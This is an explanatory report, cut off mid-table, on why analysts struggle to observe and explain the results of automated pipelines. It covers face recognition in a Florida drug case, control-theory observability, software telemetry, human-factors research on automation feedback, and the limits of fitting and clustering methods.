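# Observability of Automated Analysis: Why Analysts Struggle to Explain the Output of Multi-Step Algorithms

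## Automated analysis pipelines and the people who answer for them

An automated analysis pipeline is a series of operations on data, each taking the previous one's output as its input. Police forces, security teams, laboratories and engineering firms use pipelines to search collections of records far too large for any person to read. An analyst is the person who interprets the output and must answer for the conclusion. A system's observability is how well the analyst can tell, from what the system shows, what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Observability is often low, and can be low even when every operation is a textbook method.

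A Florida drug case shows how hard it can be for an analyst to explain an algorithm's output. In September 2015 an undercover detective in Jacksonville photographed a man during a $50 crack cocaine purchase. The detective took the pictures with an old mobile phone held to his ear as if he were on a call, so they came out slanted and partly blurred. Neither officer involved recognised the man. A crime analyst at the sheriff's office ran one picture through FACES, a face recognition system shared by police agencies across Florida, and got back several booking photographs, none with more than one star. She sent the officers the first photograph on the list, which showed Willie Lynch, along with his criminal history. When Lynch's lawyer questioned her before the trial, she said that she did not understand how the algorithm worked (Trivedi, 2019, *Florida Is Using Facial Recognition to Convict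 People*). According to the ACLU and EFF's *Amici Curiae Brief* (2019), she also did not know how many stars were possible. She did know that the first photograph on the list was not necessarily the best match.

Lynch was sentenced to eight years in prison. Both accounts come from his side of the argument, though the brief cites the court record for what the analyst said. Lynch also asked to see the other candidates. Biometric Update's *Florida legislators schooled in biometrics as appeal court rejects other matches* reported that a Florida appeals court turned him down, partly because he could not show that the other photographs, which he had never seen, resembled him.

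### Four operations, and why tools chain them

Most pipelines of this kind use four operations. One is fitting, which means choosing a model's parameters so that it matches the data as closely as possible. For example, a household that wants to know whether its latest heating bill is unusual might model a monthly bill as a + b × d, where d is the number of degrees by which the month's average temperature fell below 18°C. It then chooses the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual past bills. If this gives a = £40 and b = £6, the model predicts a bill of £100 for a month that averaged 8°C, so a bill of £150 is £50 above the prediction.

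Clustering divides records into groups by resemblance, without labels given in advance. Someone who sorts old family photographs into piles, with pictures of the same beach in one and the same kitchen in another, is clustering. Software can do something similar with numbers. One common procedure, k-means, starts with a chosen number of group centres, assigns each record to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The number of groups is a setting that people choose before the run.

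Similarity matching software scores how alike two records are and returns the closest matches. When a customer brings a flake of old paint to a paint shop, a scanner turns its colour into a few numbers, and the software lists the catalogue colours with the nearest numbers. Face recognition works the same way but uses many more numbers. The software reduces a face to a numerical template, compares it with stored templates, and returns a list of candidates with their scores.

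Such a score is easy to misread. Robert Dillon, a Florida man, is suing over his arrest on a charge of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. His lawyers argue in the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that a similarity score measures how close two templates are, so a score of 93% does not mean a 93% probability that the two pictures show the same person. They say an officer shown a "93% match" "has no way to evaluate the basis for that score". The account of the arrest is one side's allegation in a pending lawsuit, but the point about scores doesn't depend on that account. The ACLU and EFF had made the same distinction seven years earlier.

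Thresholding uses a cut-off to turn a graded score into a yes or no. A smoke alarm, for example, measures particles in the air all the time but sounds only above a set level. Many face recognition systems list every photograph with a similarity score above a cut-off, while others list a fixed number of top candidates.

All four operations are common, though each leaves something out of its result. Tools chain them because one operation often makes the next possible, or at least practical. Comparing every record with every other takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons for n records, or about 500 billion for a million records. If a clustering step first divides the million into a thousand equal groups, and the matching step compares records only within their own group, about 500 million comparisons are needed. Biologists have used this sort of shortcut on very large datasets. According to MIT, a team in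 Feng Zhang's laboratory wrote a clustering algorithm to search three large public databases for new kinds of CRISPR, the bacterial systems on which modern gene editing is based, and found 188 rare ones.

A security team can look into perhaps a few dozen alerts in a shift, so the pipeline also has to cut the scored list to a length that people can handle. Each step passes an intermediate result to the next, and the analyst usually never sees it.

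Chains like this turn up in quite different fields:

- In crime linkage, police analysts look for offences that the same person may have committed. Software codes each offence by features such as place, time and method, scores pairs of offences for resemblance, and proposes a series.
- Network security tools fit a model of a network's ordinary traffic, score new activity by how far it departs from that model, and raise an alert when the score passes a cut-off.
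- Forensic comparison covers fingerprints, faces and bullet markings. A database search returns the nearest candidates, and an examiner decides whether any of them is a match and may have to defend the decision in court.
- In sensor monitoring, engineers fit a model of how a turbine or a pump should behave under a given load, and the software flags readings that stray too far from it for too long.

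### What the analyst has to produce

In each of these fields, the pipeline's output is a lead. The analyst's job is to turn it into an explanation of a situation and test that explanation until it can withstand questioning by a manager, a client or a defence lawyer.

The fullest account of how analysts form explanations comes from research on visual analytics, the field that combines automated analysis with interactive displays. *The State of the Art in Integrating Machine Learning into Visual Analytics* (Endert, Ribarsky and colleagues, 2018) drew on three small studies: a focus group with 20 intelligence analysts, sessions in which six analysts thought aloud while working through a simulated intelligence task, and similar sessions with six librarians who had to build explanations from a set of publications. The participants constantly formed explanations, starting from a hunch or weak data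 and guessing what would account for it. They then looked for data to support the guess, and often reframed or discarded it.

Endert and colleagues describe the result as a continuum from a "loose story", a tentative explanation that happens to account for the data, to a formal argument rigorous enough to withstand interrogation in a court of law. People do not move from one to the other in a straight line, but the early work is playful, and the analyst gains by keeping alternatives open. Towards the end, the analyst has usually committed to one line of investigation and concentrates on verifying the data, the claims built on the data, and the conclusion.

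Thirty-two participants, six of them librarians standing in for analysts, are thin support for a general theory of how analysts think. But the theory is a plausible description of the job, and it identifies fairly well where the trouble arose in the Jacksonville case. A ranked list of faces is good material for a loose story, because an officer can take the first name and find out where that person was on the day. The lawyer's questions came from the other end of the continuum, where someone has to verify each claim. The analyst had only the ranking itself to support the claim that one face resembled another more than the others did. She could report what she had done with the software but couldn't explain why the list came out in that order.

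### From the control room to the data analyst

The worry about people who answer for automation they cannot follow began outside data analysis, with operators who supervise running systems such as chemical plants or airliners. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers tend to regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them the tasks designers cannot automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails, and both become harder. Skills fade without use, so operators are out of practice when they have to take over a plant that is behaving strangely. Vigilance experiments had also shown that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens.

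Bainbridge also identified a problem that practice cannot fix. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot follow the computer at its own speed, and so can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how the operator is supposed to judge them. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She wrote that if a person must monitor the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a pace that the person can follow, even when these are not the most efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer "will be unable to trace back through the system's decision sequence" to find where the disagreement begins.

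That last sentence describes the data analyst almost exactly, except that an analyst often has days to work. Lack of time causes much of the trouble for Bainbridge's operator, and she ended by noting that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. But more time is of limited use to an analyst when the sequence of decisions is not available to trace.

Her paper is a five-page argument based on other people's studies, but it has aged well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at three domains where technology plays a critical role and concluded that the technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

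In the 1990s, research on airline cockpits defined the problem more precisely. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots. It lists questions that pilots ask about their aircraft: "What is it doing now?", "How did I get into this mode?", "Why did it do this?" An automation surprise happens when the automatic flight system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. It starts with a gap between what the crew believe they have set the system up to do and what it will do. The cause can be a wrong input or a mode change that the system makes by itself in response to flight conditions.

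Crews generally discovered the gap from the aircraft's unexpected behavior, such as flying past the point where it should have begun its descent, rather than from their displays. Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when three conditions occur together: the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

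A data pipeline can easily meet all three conditions. It also lacks the cockpit's last safeguard, because an aircraft's wrong altitude eventually becomes apparent, while a wrong match looks just like a right one. Someone has to check the match against evidence from outside the pipeline. Dillon's lawyers allege that the police had such evidence in his case, including licence plate records, and left it out of the warrant application.

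Endert and colleagues made the connection to data analysis explicit. They wrote that analysts' tools were turning into systems of many interdependent "black boxes", in which it is difficult to know which inputs contributed to an output and by how much. Poor observability makes it hard for an analyst to judge whether a result falls within normal bounds, whether the system carried out an instruction correctly, or what else it did that nobody asked for. They presented this as an open challenge for designers, but they extended it from the cockpit work, so it is more a reasoned analogy than a finding about analysts.

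### Agents that build the pipeline

In every case so far, people had built the pipeline, so somebody could at least list its steps. As of late 2026, that is no longer always true. AI agents, programs that use language models to plan a task and carry it out with software tools, now assemble and run analyses themselves. In Claude Science, a research workbench from the AI company Anthropic, the agent drafts a plan, sets up the computing environment, and writes and submits the jobs. The researcher can review or revoke the agent's decisions before it submits a job.

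In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that agents running the company's Claude models had explored DNA datasets and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system's function is still unknown, and *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that the discovery was causing controversy by early October. Zhang's team had searched for similar systems, but with a clustering algorithm they had written themselves.

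Nobody can tell from the enzyme system itself how the agents arrived at it or how much the scientists' direction mattered. That would require a record that a person could read and defend, showing which steps the agents chose, what information they had when they chose them, and where a scientist intervened.

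## What makes an automated system observable

A full record of what Anthropic's agents did would help anyone who had to defend the enzyme discovery. Whether it would also make the search observable depends on which of three professions' definitions is used. In control engineering, a system is observable if someone can calculate its internal state from its measurements. In software engineering, observability is how well engineers can investigate a running program through the data it produces. This report has so far used the definition from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, in which a system is observable if people can tell what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

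An analyst needs observability in the human factors sense. The other two senses still matter, because control theory sets a limit on what any display could achieve and software engineering supplies much of the data a display uses.

### Calculating what the sensors don't measure

The term "observability" dates to 1960, when the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* how much someone can learn about a machine from partial measurements. He defined a system's state as the smallest set of numbers someone needs now to predict its later behaviour. The outputs are the quantities that instruments measure directly. A system is completely observable if its outputs over a finite period are enough to determine its entire state exactly.

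The state of a train moving along a straight track at a constant speed consists of its position and its speed. Someone who tracks the position can work out the speed from two readings and the time between them, but someone who has only the speedometer can't work out the position, because trains 3 km and 300 km down the line give identical readings if they are moving at the same speed.

A general test for observability represents the state as a column x of n numbers that changes at the rate Ax, and the sensor reading as Cx, where A and C are matrices. The matrices C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ are stacked into one. Multiplied by x, they give the reading, its rate of change, the rate of change of that rate, and so on. The system is observable if and only if the stacked matrix has rank n, which means that n of its rows each carry information that the others don't contain. Equivalently, Hogg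 (2025) explains in *Advanced Control Systems* that two states are indistinguishable if multiplying the difference between them by the stacked matrix gives zero.

Yadav (2016), in *Output feedback control, Observability and Observer design*, applies the test to a two-number system like the train, for which A has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0):

| The sensor reads | C | CA | Rank | Observable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
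| Position | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | Yes |
| Position plus speed | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 | Yes |
| Speed | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | No |

In the middle row, the sensor shows only the sum of position and speed, but we can work out both from how the reading changes. If the reading is 5 and rises by 2 every second, the speed must be 2, so the position is 3. Watching the speedometer for longer does not reveal the position. Kalman proved that once a row in the sequence adds nothing new, no later row does either.

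The train's position cannot be determined because no instrument measures it and it does not affect anything that an instrument does measure. Yadav gives this as the general way systems become unobservable. This also fairly describes an intermediate result that a pipeline uses once and discards, if it leaves no trace in the output.

Feeding inputs to a pipeline and studying its outputs may not reveal how it works. Kalman (1963) showed in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* that the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of a linear system that is both observable and controllable (able to be steered by the inputs). Very different mechanisms can therefore fit the same record of inputs and outputs. For some systems whose equations change over time, both a stable and an unstable mechanism fit, so the record can't establish whether the system is stable.

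The idea of indistinguishable states carries over to data analysis. If a pipeline has a cut-off of 0.80, scores of 0.81 and 0.99 both come out as "yes", and an analyst can't recover the score from the "yes" alone. The rank test mostly doesn't carry over, because it applies to linear systems with known equations, and a pipeline with a cut-off is not linear.

Control theory also has a weaker condition, detectability, which requires only that the unstable parts of the state be observable. Parts that decay on their own can remain unobservable. By analogy, an analyst needs to see only the numbers inside a pipeline that could change the conclusion.

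Kalman's observer uses an exact model of the system, which analysts rarely have. To recover the system's state, it runs a copy of the system's equations beside the real system and corrects the copy whenever its predicted reading differs from the actual one. In one of Yadav's simulations, the copy started with the wrong position and speed and matched the real system after about two seconds. Analysts also compare the pipeline with a model, but theirs is a rough mental one.

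### Logs, metrics and traces

Software engineers borrowed the term "observability" when their programs became too spread out for anyone to follow. A purchase from an online shop may pass through dozens of small programs on different computers, and any of them can fail. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides tools for collecting data from such programs, defines it as the ability to understand a system's internal state by examining its outputs.

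Observability in software resembles Kalman's definition, but developers add the outputs on purpose. A log is a list of events with their times, such as "payment refused, 14:02:07". A metric is a number tracked over time, such as purchases per second. A trace follows one purchase through all the programs that handle it. Adding the code that produces these signals is called instrumentation.

Control engineers often have to work out whether the existing sensors are enough, while software developers can usually add more instrumentation. Kalman's method also requires knowing the system's equations, whereas OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* describes asking questions about a system "without knowing its inner workings". This approach appeals to software teams because it lets them investigate some faults nobody foresaw. They can't investigate all of them, because developers choose most of the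 signals before anything goes wrong, and a new question may need new code.

Telemetry of this kind mainly helps engineers keep a service running. For a face search, it might show that the matching step took four seconds, returned 20 candidates and raised no errors. A sheriff's analyst could see all of that and still not know why one candidate ranked above another. Developers can also record the reasons for a ranking, but somebody has to decide that the analyst will need them.

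### Feedback for the person in charge

The human factors sense of observability grew out of accidents in which the automation worked as designed. In *The 'Problem' with Automation* (1990), the psychologist Donald Norman argued that the fault usually lay in poor feedback rather than "over-automation". One of his cases was a Boeing 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the pull to one side until it reached its limit, and the aircraft then rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman compared the autopilot, which did not report its corrections, with a human first officer, who would probably have mentioned that the aircraft needed more and more correction to fly straight.

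Twelve years later, *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) named observability as one of two basic requirements for automation that works well with people. Users must be able to see what automated agents are doing and will do next "relative to the state of the process". The other requirement, directability, is that users can easily redirect the agents when they see a need to step in. A display that only lists the machine's actions is not enough for observability, because users must also be able to relate those actions to the state of the process. Norman's crew needed to know both how much correction the autopilot was applying and that level flight should not have needed so much.

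*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of ice on a wing, which makes the lift uneven. The automation corrects for this without showing the crew, who may learn of the trouble only when the automation is close to its limit, and take over late or unprepared. Designers usually respond by adding an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues object that such an alarm tends to go off too early, and become a nuisance, or too late. They want a machine to signal when it is having trouble but has not yet failed, and they admit that nobody has a general way to make a machine determine this.

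They also point out that a signal is useful only if whoever receives it can interpret it. They recommend making automation's intentions obvious, against the common advice to build systems that people barely notice.

Data pipelines can also compensate invisibly. A clustering program that must assign every record to a group will put an odd record in the nearest one, however far away. Unless the program also reports the distance, the odd record looks like any other member of the group.

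The definition best suited to analysts comes from MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that does research for the government. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, call automation observable when its users get "the needed level of insight" into where its information comes from and how it works out its recommendations and predictions. They turned the research literature into requirements that a developer could write into a contract, many with an example attached. Several would suit an analysis pipeline:

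- It should give information about its past performance in specific conditions. For instance, a targeting system is 98% accurate in dry weather and 93% accurate in rain.
- It should give the context of its actions. An autonomous telescope that closes its dome notifies the user that the reason is high wind, with more wind forecast.
- It should show intermediate results in a form that people can understand. A planning system lets its users open up a calculation and see how much weight each factor received.
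- It should show where its information came from, when someone last updated it, and what assumptions the calculations rest on.

McDermott and colleagues classify the last of these under trust, but it follows directly from their definition of observability. The requirement on intermediate results is the most important for a chain of operations, but it has little support. The guide traces it to a single earlier publication and does not measure how much it helps.

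The guide expects the people who build a particular system to work out what counts as "needed" by interviewing at least three to five experienced people in each role that will use it. That is reasonable, because a police analyst and a turbine engineer need different details, but the definition is incomplete until someone has studied the job.

Feedback matters even more when the machine can act without permission. In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), Sidney Dekker and David Woods examined the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led the flight software to treat the aircraft's nose as dangerously high, and the software repeatedly pushed it down. The software was wrong about the situation, strong because it had the authority to move the controls, and silent because it gave the crew little sign of what it was doing or why. Before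 the first crash, the pilots' manual did not describe the software.

Most pipelines do less than that. They produce a lead and leave the action to a person, which helps only if the person can see enough to question the lead.

### Predictability and directability

Observability concerns what people can tell about a system from what it shows them, which is different from predictability, or whether they can form correct expectations of it. A smoke alarm is predictable but barely observable, because it doesn't show how close the air is to the level that sets it off. A satellite navigation app is observable when it announces that it is changing the route because of an accident ahead, even if the driver didn't predict the change.

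Sources differ on whether observability includes seeing what the machine will do next. Christoffersen and Woods include it, while McDermott and colleagues treat it separately as predictability, which they describe as forward-looking observability. It seems better to include it in observability when the system shows what it will do next. A fighter aircraft's ground-avoidance system does this by moving two markers together until they touch and the automatic pull-up begins. Klein and colleagues note that the more a machine adapts to its user, the harder it may be for the user to predict what it will do.

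Directability is the ability to control what a system does. An analyst who can move a cut-off and rerun the search has some directability, even without knowing what the scores mean. An analyst who can see that the search relied on a badly lit photograph but can't replace it has observability without directability. Each is much more useful with the other, since being able to redirect a system is of little use to someone who can't tell when it needs redirecting.

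### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Transparency usually means that information about a system is available, but people disagree about which information. A model from the US Army Research Laboratory gives one answer. Jessie Chen and colleagues, in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014), adapted a standard account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is there, understands it and anticipates what will follow. They divided what an automated agent should convey into three matching levels:

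- Level 1 is what the agent is doing and trying to achieve. A crime linkage program might show that it is comparing a new burglary with 4,000 old ones to find a series.
- Level 2 is the reasoning behind its actions. The program might show that it added the burglary to a series because the time of day and the method of entry matched.
- Level 3 is what the agent expects to happen, and how uncertain it is. The program might show where it expects the next offence in the series, with a range of likely places.

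These levels correspond closely to "what", "why" and "next" in the human factors definition of observability. MITRE's guide cites the model as the source of its requirement that automation communicate its projections and their uncertainty. However, the levels describe what the designers put on the screen, while observability also depends on whether the person can use it. More transparency of this kind doesn't guarantee better decisions, so its effect on them has to be tested in experiments.

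The philosopher of science Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020). Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, structural transparency is knowledge of how programmers wrote it in code, and run transparency is knowledge of how that code ran on a particular occasion, with particular data and hardware. Someone can have one without the others. For example, a mathematician may understand k-means without having seen the k-means program that a police force bought, and the programmer who wrote it may not know which records the force loaded on a given day.

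Creel wanted to help scientists explain their results and catch artefacts, which are results produced by the computer or the code rather than the thing under study. Full transparency is often impossible in large systems, so she recommends working out which kind of transparency a task needs. Her division accounts for a problem that the Army model can miss, which is that a display may give the sensible reason the designers intended for a result while a mistake in the code makes the program do something else.

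An analyst usually cares most about the run, because they have to answer for one particular result. The algorithm and the code matter when they help explain that result.

Writers use "interpretability" and "explainability" loosely, sometimes interchangeably. It helps to call a model interpretable if a person can follow it directly, like the heating formula with its two numbers, and to call a result explainable if a person can be given an account of it, often afterwards and by a separate method. An interpretable model can be part of a pipeline that is hard to observe. If an earlier step discards a third of the heating bills without reporting it, the household can still follow the formula but can't tell why the two numbers came out as they did. An explanation can also be clear and convincing but wrong about what the computer did.

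### Three awkward cases

A complete log doesn't make a pipeline observable to an analyst if it is too long to read. Suppose a program makes 500 million comparisons and logs each one on its own line. The log would meet a software engineer's standard for good instrumentation, because in principle someone could reconstruct the whole computation from it. But an analyst reading one line per second without a break would need almost 16 years to finish it, and the analyst has to justify the result this month.

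Software engineers know this problem well. Surfing Complexity's *The perils of outcome-based analysis* argues that tools for collecting and displaying signals are only a platform. The quality of the result depends on the model of the system that people build into it, from the system's purpose down to its smallest parts, and on their model of how users see and think. In slides for engineers who keep large services running, Nolan (2023) recommends summaries that let operators drill down to every detail, along with an explanation of why each automated action happened. Nolan also warns against summaries that strongly suggest a cause. The same log begins to make the pipeline observable if an analyst can extract and understand the 40 lines that concern one match.

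Publishing the formula is another kind of openness that can fall short. Suppose an energy company publishes its rule for flagging unusual bills. The company fits the earlier heating formula, a + b × d, to past bills and flags any bill more than £30 above the prediction. It flags a household's £150 bill for a month that averaged 8°C, so d was 10. If the fitted values of a and b were £40 and £6, the prediction was £100 and the rule worked as published. But suppose the company had accidentally included a previous tenant's bills, and the household's bills alone would have given £50 and £9. The prediction would then have been £140, and the company would not have flagged the bill.

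The company has hidden nothing about its method, and the household knows the algorithm and may even have the code. But without the fitted values and the list of bills used to fit them, the household can't tell whether the flag reflects its own heating or the company's mistake. It lacks what Creel calls run transparency, so the pipeline is not observable to it.

A system can be observable even when its information about the world is wrong. A navigation app shows its route, the six minutes the route saves, and the next turn, which leads to a bridge that closed yesterday. The driver can tell what the app is doing, why, and what it will do next, so the app is observable by the human factors definition. That definition should not be narrowed to include only correct systems, because people need observability most when a system is wrong.

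A machine can't be relied on to detect this sort of error. Woods (2025), in *When AI agents misbehave*, calls such machines literal-minded, following a warning that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in 1950. A literal-minded machine cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the actual world, though its actions may be sensible given the model. Someone has to bring in outside evidence, such as a road sign. A display can make that easier by showing the system's assumptions. If the app shows that its map is a week old, the driver has a reason to take the sign seriously. In a similar example from MITRE's guide, a cockpit assistant recommends a flight path and notifies the pilot that it did not consider the wind.

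### Observable to whom?

In all three cases the verdict depended partly on the person. Someone with the right training might make sense of a log that baffles a colleague. This does not necessarily mean that observability is a fact about people, as whether a book is interesting might be.

In control theory, the same train is observable with a position sensor but not with a speedometer. Peet, in *Modern Control Systems*, therefore defines observability for a pair consisting of the system's equations and the chosen measurements. Observability in this sense is a relation, but whether it holds is a matter of fact that can be checked by computing the rank of a matrix. Solubility is also objective even though it depends on the solvent, since salt dissolves in water but not in cooking oil.

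The human version of observability also depends on a person's training, the question they are trying to answer and the time they have. A claim that a pipeline is observable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies all three. An example of a complete claim is "a trained analyst can find out within an hour which features put this burglary in the series", which someone can test by giving the task to several analysts.

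Part of the objection still holds. Kalman's observer knows the equations and makes no mistakes, so there is only one such observer to consider. Real analysts differ, so no single number will describe how observable a system is to all of them. MITRE's guide, for example, includes a form on which users rate a system's observability as high, medium or low, which measures their impressions more than what they can find out. Kalman had not settled the question of degree even for his idealised observer, and he ended his 1960 paper by asking whether observability could be a numerical quantity instead of a yes or no.

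If training can make a system more observable, a vendor can blame every failure on the customer's training. To prevent this, evaluators should specify the observers before judging the system, and choose the people who will actually use it, with the training and time they have.

When two different computations put exactly the same information on the screen, no observer can tell from the screen which one took place. The Jacksonville analyst didn't know how many stars a photograph could receive, which one sentence of training would have fixed. But she couldn't have worked out why the software ranked one face above another from just a star rating and a place on a list, however much training she had.

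## What fitting, clustering, matching and thresholding each leave out

The software in Jacksonville reduced long lists of numbers to a few photographs with stars. Fitting, clustering and thresholding also turn many numbers into a few, which is why people use them. But an analyst will struggle to answer a question that depends on the discarded numbers. This can happen even with a single operation that works correctly.

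### Fitting a model when many models fit

The household fitted its heating formula by least squares, the most common method. The quantity it minimised was the sum of the squared residuals (the differences between actual and predicted bills):

Σ (yᵢ − a − b × dᵢ)²

where yᵢ is the bill for month i and dᵢ is how many degrees below 18°C that month averaged. Squaring stops positive and negative residuals from cancelling out. It also makes a bill that is £20 off count four times as much as one that is £10 off.

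The program reports a and b, and perhaps the sum of the squared residuals, but often not the separate residuals. A sum of 1,800 could come from two bills that are £30 off in opposite directions, or from eighteen bills that are £10 off. The household needs to know which, because a bill £50 above the prediction is much stranger when the other bills all fall within £10 of their predictions. The program has already calculated the residuals, so it could easily show them.

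The output is harder to explain when the data can't determine the parameters. Suppose all the past bills come from months that averaged 8°C, so d is always 10. The bills then determine only a + 10b. Setting a to £40 and b to £6 predicts a bill of £100, and so does setting them to £70 and £3. For a month that averages −2°C, where d is 20, the first pair predicts £160 and the second £130. A bill from a much colder month would help, but more bills from 8°C months would not, just as watching the speedometer for longer doesn't reveal the train's position.

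Real data are rarely this bad. If d varied between 9 and 11, least squares would give a single answer, but small changes in the bills would change a and b a lot. Statisticians report a standard error beside each parameter to show how uncertain it is, and an analyst should ask for it. However, the standard error is calculated on the assumption that the formula is right.

The statistician Leo Breiman thought his colleagues took this for granted far too often. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), he pointed out that many different formulas usually fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon Effect, after the Japanese film in which four people report the same facts about a death but tell very different stories about what happened.

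Breiman's simplest example is a search for the best five predictors out of 30. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five. People usually pick the set with the smallest sum of squared residuals, but many others generally come within 1% of it. Breiman illustrated such near-ties with three equations. Together they use 14 of the 30 variables, and only one variable appears in more than one equation, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other. An analyst asked which factors mattered could give three different answers, each with about the same support from the data.

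More flexible models have the same problem. Breiman ran a small neural network 100 times on simple three-variable data, with a new random start each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on test data. He also found that removing a random 2–3% of the data could produce quite a different decision tree (a model that predicts by asking a series of yes-or-no questions) with almost exactly the same accuracy.

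Checking the residuals can miss a bad formula. Breiman simulated data in seven dimensions with a curved relationship, and the standard tests rejected a straight-line model only when the curvature was extreme. He also reported that William Cleveland, one of the founders of residual analysis, admitted at a 1993 seminar that residual analysis could not uncover poor fit in more than four or five dimensions. A residual plot with no visible pattern is therefore good evidence for the heating formula, which has one variable, but weak evidence for a model with 30.

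Most of this is Breiman's brief account of his own experience, and the share of near-ties will vary a lot between datasets. But his conclusion has lasted. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, infers from it that people who model how their data arose would be unable to tell which model generated the data.

One remedy is to average many models. Breiman cites a study of toxic chemicals in which each model used four of 15 variables. Averaging models fitted to random resamples of the data was significantly more accurate and more stable than using a single model. But the average is harder to explain because it uses more than four variables. Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and gave forests, which take a vote among many trees, an F.

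Another response is to use the model only for prediction and not claim that it is true. *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling* defends Bayesian statistics, which Breiman had dismissed, partly because it can be used this way. The household can then call a bill higher than predicted without claiming that £6 is the real cost of a degree.

That is enough when the competing models agree about the case at hand. But at −2°C the two heating formulas differ by £30, so a bill of £165 is ordinary under one and suspicious under the other. The most useful thing an analyst can do is fit several models that are about equally good and check whether the conclusion holds in all of them. If it does, it matters much less which model is right; otherwise, the conclusion depends on a choice of model that the analyst can't justify from the data.

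### Clustering and groups that may not exist

K-means looks for the grouping with the smallest value of

Σ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²

where xᵢ is record i, cᵢ is the centre of the group it belongs to, and the bars stand for the distance between them. The analyst normally receives a group label for each record. The label doesn't show how close the record came to joining a different group, or whether the groups would have appeared at all if the program had started somewhere else.

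The starting point matters because no known fast method is guaranteed to find the best grouping of a large collection. *A K-Means, Ward and DBSCAN repeatability study* (Bertrand, Mephu Nguifo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure as greedy, meaning that it makes the best available choice at each step and can stop at a grouping that is not the best overall. For example, suppose four records at the corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 2 high are to be split into two groups. If the starting centres are the two left-hand corners, the procedure groups the bottom pair and the top pair, and the sum of squared distances from the records to their group centres is 16. If it starts from the two bottom corners, it groups the left pair and the right pair, and the sum is 4. Further steps don't improve either result.

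Researchers generally run k-means many times and keep the result with the smallest sum of squared distances. Repeating a run exactly can be difficult, even with the same starting centres. Bertrand and colleagues got inconsistent results from k-means in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, when it ran on more than two parallel threads. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Bertrand and colleagues suspect a fault in how the library manages its threads. Anyone who reruns k-means to check a result should fix the number of threads as well as the starting centres.

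Analysts also can't use the formula to choose the number of groups, because adding a group never increases the smallest possible sum, and the sum is zero when every record has its own group. They instead use a separate measure, such as the silhouette, which compares how close a record is to its own group and to the nearest other group. The silhouette is near 1 for records in compact, well-separated groups and near 0 for records on the border between two groups.

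Another popular check is stability, or whether different starting points lead to the same groups. Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026), in *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*, tested it on simulated datasets, each with 2,000 records and six variables. They measured agreement between runs on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no better than chance. In random data with no groups, k-means still produced ten, with profiles that looked convincingly different. Agreement between runs was only 0.33, so in this case the check correctly cast doubt on the groups.

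Agreement between repeated k-means runs failed to reveal that a single cloud of correlated data had no groups. The cloud was long and thin, so there was one obvious place to cut it, and every run split it into the same two halves, with an agreement of 1.00. The silhouette score was a better warning. It was about 0.26 for this cloud, compared with 0.82 for data in which Pinto and colleagues had planted five real groups.

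Correlated variables are very common, which seriously limits what stability can prove. Stability is stronger evidence in some fields than in others. *Moving Past Single Metrics* (2025) notes that biologists treat a stable cluster as a sign of something real, such as a type of cell, but that stable clusters of texts need not be meaningful or useful.

Showing that the groups differ significantly doesn't help much either, because k-means has already separated them. Pinto and colleagues cite Chen and Witten, who showed that ordinary tests find too many differences when researchers run them on the data they used to form the groups.

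The choice of algorithm can matter as much as the start. Sorooshyari, Rivas and Tibshirani (2026), in *ERICA*, took three sets of gene measurements from breast tumours, a disease in which influential clustering studies had established four molecular subtypes. They repeatedly clustered a random 80% of the tumours, assigned the remaining 20% to the resulting groups, and recorded where each tumour went. They did this 200 times for each number of groups from two to eight. They used k-means and two hierarchical methods, which build large groups by merging smaller ones. The most appropriate number of groups by their main measure was:

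| Dataset | K-means | First hierarchical method | Second hierarchical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainz | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Transbig | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| VDX | 5 | 2 | 6 |

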